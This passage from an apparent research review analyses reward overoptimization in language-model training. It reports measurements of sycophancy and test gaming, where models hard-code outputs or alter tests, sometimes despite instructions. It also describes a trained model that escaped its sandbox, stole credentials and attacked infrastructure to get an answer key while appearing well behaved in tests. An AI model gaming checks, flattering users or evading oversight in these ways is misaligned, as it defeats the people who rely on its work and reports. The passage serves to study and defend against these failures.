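A stronger KL penalty would limit the shift but weaken every other preference too. Keeping agreement at 40 percent requires a strength of about 0.45. A correct preference worth 0.5 points would then multiply the odds of the better response by 3, compared with 148 at a strength of 0.1. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the general reason that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, only the proxy determines which one the penalized policy favors.

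Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They added a wrong belief to factual questions, for example by having the user say "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

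They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the responses, because that person is likely to share the mistaken belief. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings are collected this way. No one has yet tested the conjecture by comparing users' ratings with independent annotators' ratings of the same responses.

The proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example, subtracting 0.2 points returns agreement to exactly 30 percent. The paper proves that, of all policies that do not increase sycophancy, the corrected policy is the closest to the uncorrected one. Applying the correction requires knowing which beliefs are false and which responses endorse them, and the ratings do not contain this information. A detector of agreement would be another learned proxy that optimization might exploit.

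Lambert concludes more broadly that overoptimization is a problem of measurement, not generalization. That fits sycophancy but not the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where the gold model's labels measured the right thing by definition and the gold score still declined.

### Programs that run tests

When a language model writes code, the proxy is often a program that runs the code on a set of tests. In what researchers call test gaming, a policy passes the tests without solving the task, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the tests.

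A fixed test program makes no estimates, so it cannot have extrapolation error in the strict sense. Test gaming partly resembles it, because tests cover only some of the inputs that the code should handle, and a policy can exploit the gap. More tests would help with this, just as more data help a critic, but not against a policy that can change the tests.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* measured sycophancy and test gaming before and after reinforcement learning. The proxy was a learned reward model, even for code. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All figures are percentages except helpfulness, which is a score.

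| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Test gaming | Solved, by hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| With a reward model ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| With an exploit detector | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The KL penalty and the ensemble undid less than half of the increase in gaming, and both reduced helpfulness. The detector described earlier, which here lowers the reward for responses that look exploitative, did much better on every measure. It was trained with extra checks on which responses were genuine.

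The starting policy already showed both failures. If nothing else changed, the rise in sycophancy would correspond to a coverage coefficient of about 1.5 and the rise in gaming to one of about 8.7, compared with 10,000 in the original 10,000-response example. A rate of 3.8 percent is small, but any reasonable threshold for support would include it.

Large commercial models also game tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, the model gamed 37.5 percent of a set of coding problems that have no legitimate solution, and 20 percent when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45 percent without that instruction and 37.5 percent with it. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where an honest attempt can succeed. But both models still gamed some problems after being told not to, so missing information about the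 task doesn't fully explain the behavior.

Individual cases are even weaker evidence of frequency. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note that the evaluation organization METR has described leading models exploiting visible tests. They treat these cases as examples under particular conditions, not as estimates of prevalence, and warn that similar symptoms may have different causes.

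### Exploits known from pretraining

A robot's policy has to find a movement that its proxy overrates by chance during training, but a language model may have already learned about an exploit from its pretraining text, which probably includes many descriptions of how people and programs cheat on tests.

Some experiments deliberately give a model knowledge of exploits. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model this information through extra documents or its prompt. They then trained it in coding environments from the company's real training runs, and it learned to exploit them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* summarizes the wider finding that a model can acquire more strategic misbehavior after learning to exploit a proxy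 in one domain, such as appearing compliant only while it is observed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a model about errors in reward models before training it to exploit them. These experiments show what a model can do with knowledge of an exploit, but not how much of that knowledge ordinary pretraining provides.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) later studied the effect of exploitable environments on a larger scale. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to obtain an answer key. The model they started from never made unauthorized attacks. The trained model appeared well behaved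 in tests that had no clear grader.

OpenAI's alignment research blog calls such behavior reward-seeking, meaning that a model represents what its grader rewards and adjusts its behavior accordingly. In offline Q-learning, by contrast, a policy exploits particular errors in a particular critic. If designers replace the critic, the policy needs further training to find new errors. A reward-seeking model can look for weaknesses in a grader it has not encountered before. How rarely the starting policy used an exploit is therefore a poor guide to how likely the trained model is to use it.

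Qi and colleagues chose their environments because they were exploitable, so their run represents what might happen without Anthropic's usual precautions. Anthropic still regards the risk as practical. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, it reports that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as what appeared later. It has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehavior, which corrects the proxy instead of restricting the policy. It also expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

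### What the training record leaves out

Finding such environments requires information from outside the training process. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Moya, Thornley and Lin, proves this for a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so it would proceed identically if all the accepted responses were correct. No monitor that relies on the training record alone can distinguish the two cases, however many responses it examines. For the same reason, no adjustment to training based on that record is guaranteed to make wrong responses rarer without also making correct ones rarer.

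This is a worst-case result, because it allows any accepted response to be the wrong one. In practice, a language model that reads the code often has some information about what a real solution looks like. A monitor can therefore learn to recognize exploits from pretraining, just as a policy can learn to use them.

A small number of true labels may be enough. Moya and colleagues trained a language model to replace digits according to a set of rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. The prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check. In earlier fine-tuning, 30 percent of the examples had taught the model to copy the hint. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced correct answers to almost none.

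The next experiment added audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. At each step, the method lowers the probability of the wrong answers that the audits found and adjusts the update so that overall acceptance keeps rising at about the same rate. When all accepted responses were audited, 97.2 percent of the final answers were correct, compared with 95.2 percent when a quarter were audited. The task had a single exploit that was easy to recognize, which probably made partial auditing look better than it would in a realistic setting.

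### Penalties toward a clean reference policy

Defenders of the usual penalties can reply that most starting policies seldom exploit their graders, so penalizing drift from such a policy should keep exploits rare. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the main tool against overoptimization in practice.

The formula for the KL-optimal policy supports this. Suppose a checker scores accepted responses 1 and all others 0. The formula then multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/β), so the share of exploits among accepted responses stays the same as under the reference policy. If 20 percent of the reference policy's responses are correct and 1 percent are exploits, then exploits make up 4.8 percent of accepted responses at every penalty strength. With β = 0.1, the trained policy is correct about 95 percent of the time. If exploits also make up 20 percent of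 the reference policy's responses, the trained policy can be correct at most half the time.

The chi-squared penalty and best-of-N also preserve the share, since they treat responses with equal scores equally. A support constraint would allow a policy that produces only exploits, because both kinds of response are in the support and have the same score. In the lineworld, by contrast, a support constraint was better because the critic correctly rated the less common step higher. When a checker gives exploits and solutions the same score, the frequencies in the reference policy are the best evidence available, and a support constraint ignores them.

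A KL penalty offers some protection even if the proxy scores exploits higher than solutions. To raise the rate of exploits from ε to p, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least

p · log(p/ε) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

Raising the exploit rate from one in a million responses to one in two takes at least 6.2 nats. Raising it from 3.8 to 56.9 percent, as the Llama model did in the gaming experiment, can take as little as 1.2 nats. The protection therefore depends heavily on how rarely the reference policy produces exploits.

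In simulations by Moya and colleagues, starting with fewer exploits helped even without a penalty. When exploits made up 10 percent of accepted responses at the start, correctness rose along with the checker's reward. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. One reason is that exploits contribute to each training update in proportion to their share, so a larger share can reinforce its own growth.

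*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives contrary evidence from policies that share parameters across prompts. Across variations of the task, between 5.1 and 100 percent of outputs were exploits after training, and accuracy ranged from 92.6 percent down to zero. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt always ended with fewer exploits than its base model, so the harm came from learning across prompts. Presumably, an exploit that works on many prompts is reinforced by all of them, while each correct solution has to be learned separately.

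Learning across prompts can also suppress exploits, in which case a KL penalty does harm. In one such setting, a penalty of strength 0.3 returned the share of exploits to its level among the base model's accepted answers, about 10 points higher than without a penalty. Accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. The penalty helps only if the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would otherwise produce.

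For Llama, the KL penalty reduced test gaming from 56.9 to 43.7 percent, but it also lowered the share of problems solved. If the proxy had scored exploits and solutions equally, the formula would predict, given the starting rates, that exploits made up about a tenth of accepted responses. The actual rate was much higher, which suggests either that the reward model scored exploits above solutions or that training ended far from the policy in the formula.

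### Extrapolation by pretrained reward models

Another reply is that a pretrained reward model may extrapolate correctly because it has learned much more than the comparisons contain. The repaired judge is an encouraging example. The negatives added to its training data were full sentences from attempted solutions, yet it also rejected punctuation marks and single words in other languages. The sycophancy results also support this reply. On 60 to 70 percent of the prompts containing a false belief, reward models scored correction above agreement, and optimizing against them improved the answers.

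But a policy under optimization encounters atypical errors. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* sorted responses with very high proxy scores into genuine answers and exploits. It found 32 genuine answers and 74 exploits in the sycophancy task, 10 and 109 in a task where the reward model favored length, and 2 and 303 in coding. A reward model can therefore be right about most unfamiliar responses while exploits still make up most of the small group with the highest scores.

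Policies also generalize from pretraining, sometimes in the wrong direction. In the same experiments, a policy that learned to exploit only the coding reward increased its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 percent before training to 58.7 percent, although nothing had rewarded it for agreeing with users. An exploit that a language model learns in one task can change its behavior in another, unlike a critic's error on Hopper, which affects how the robot moves in that task.
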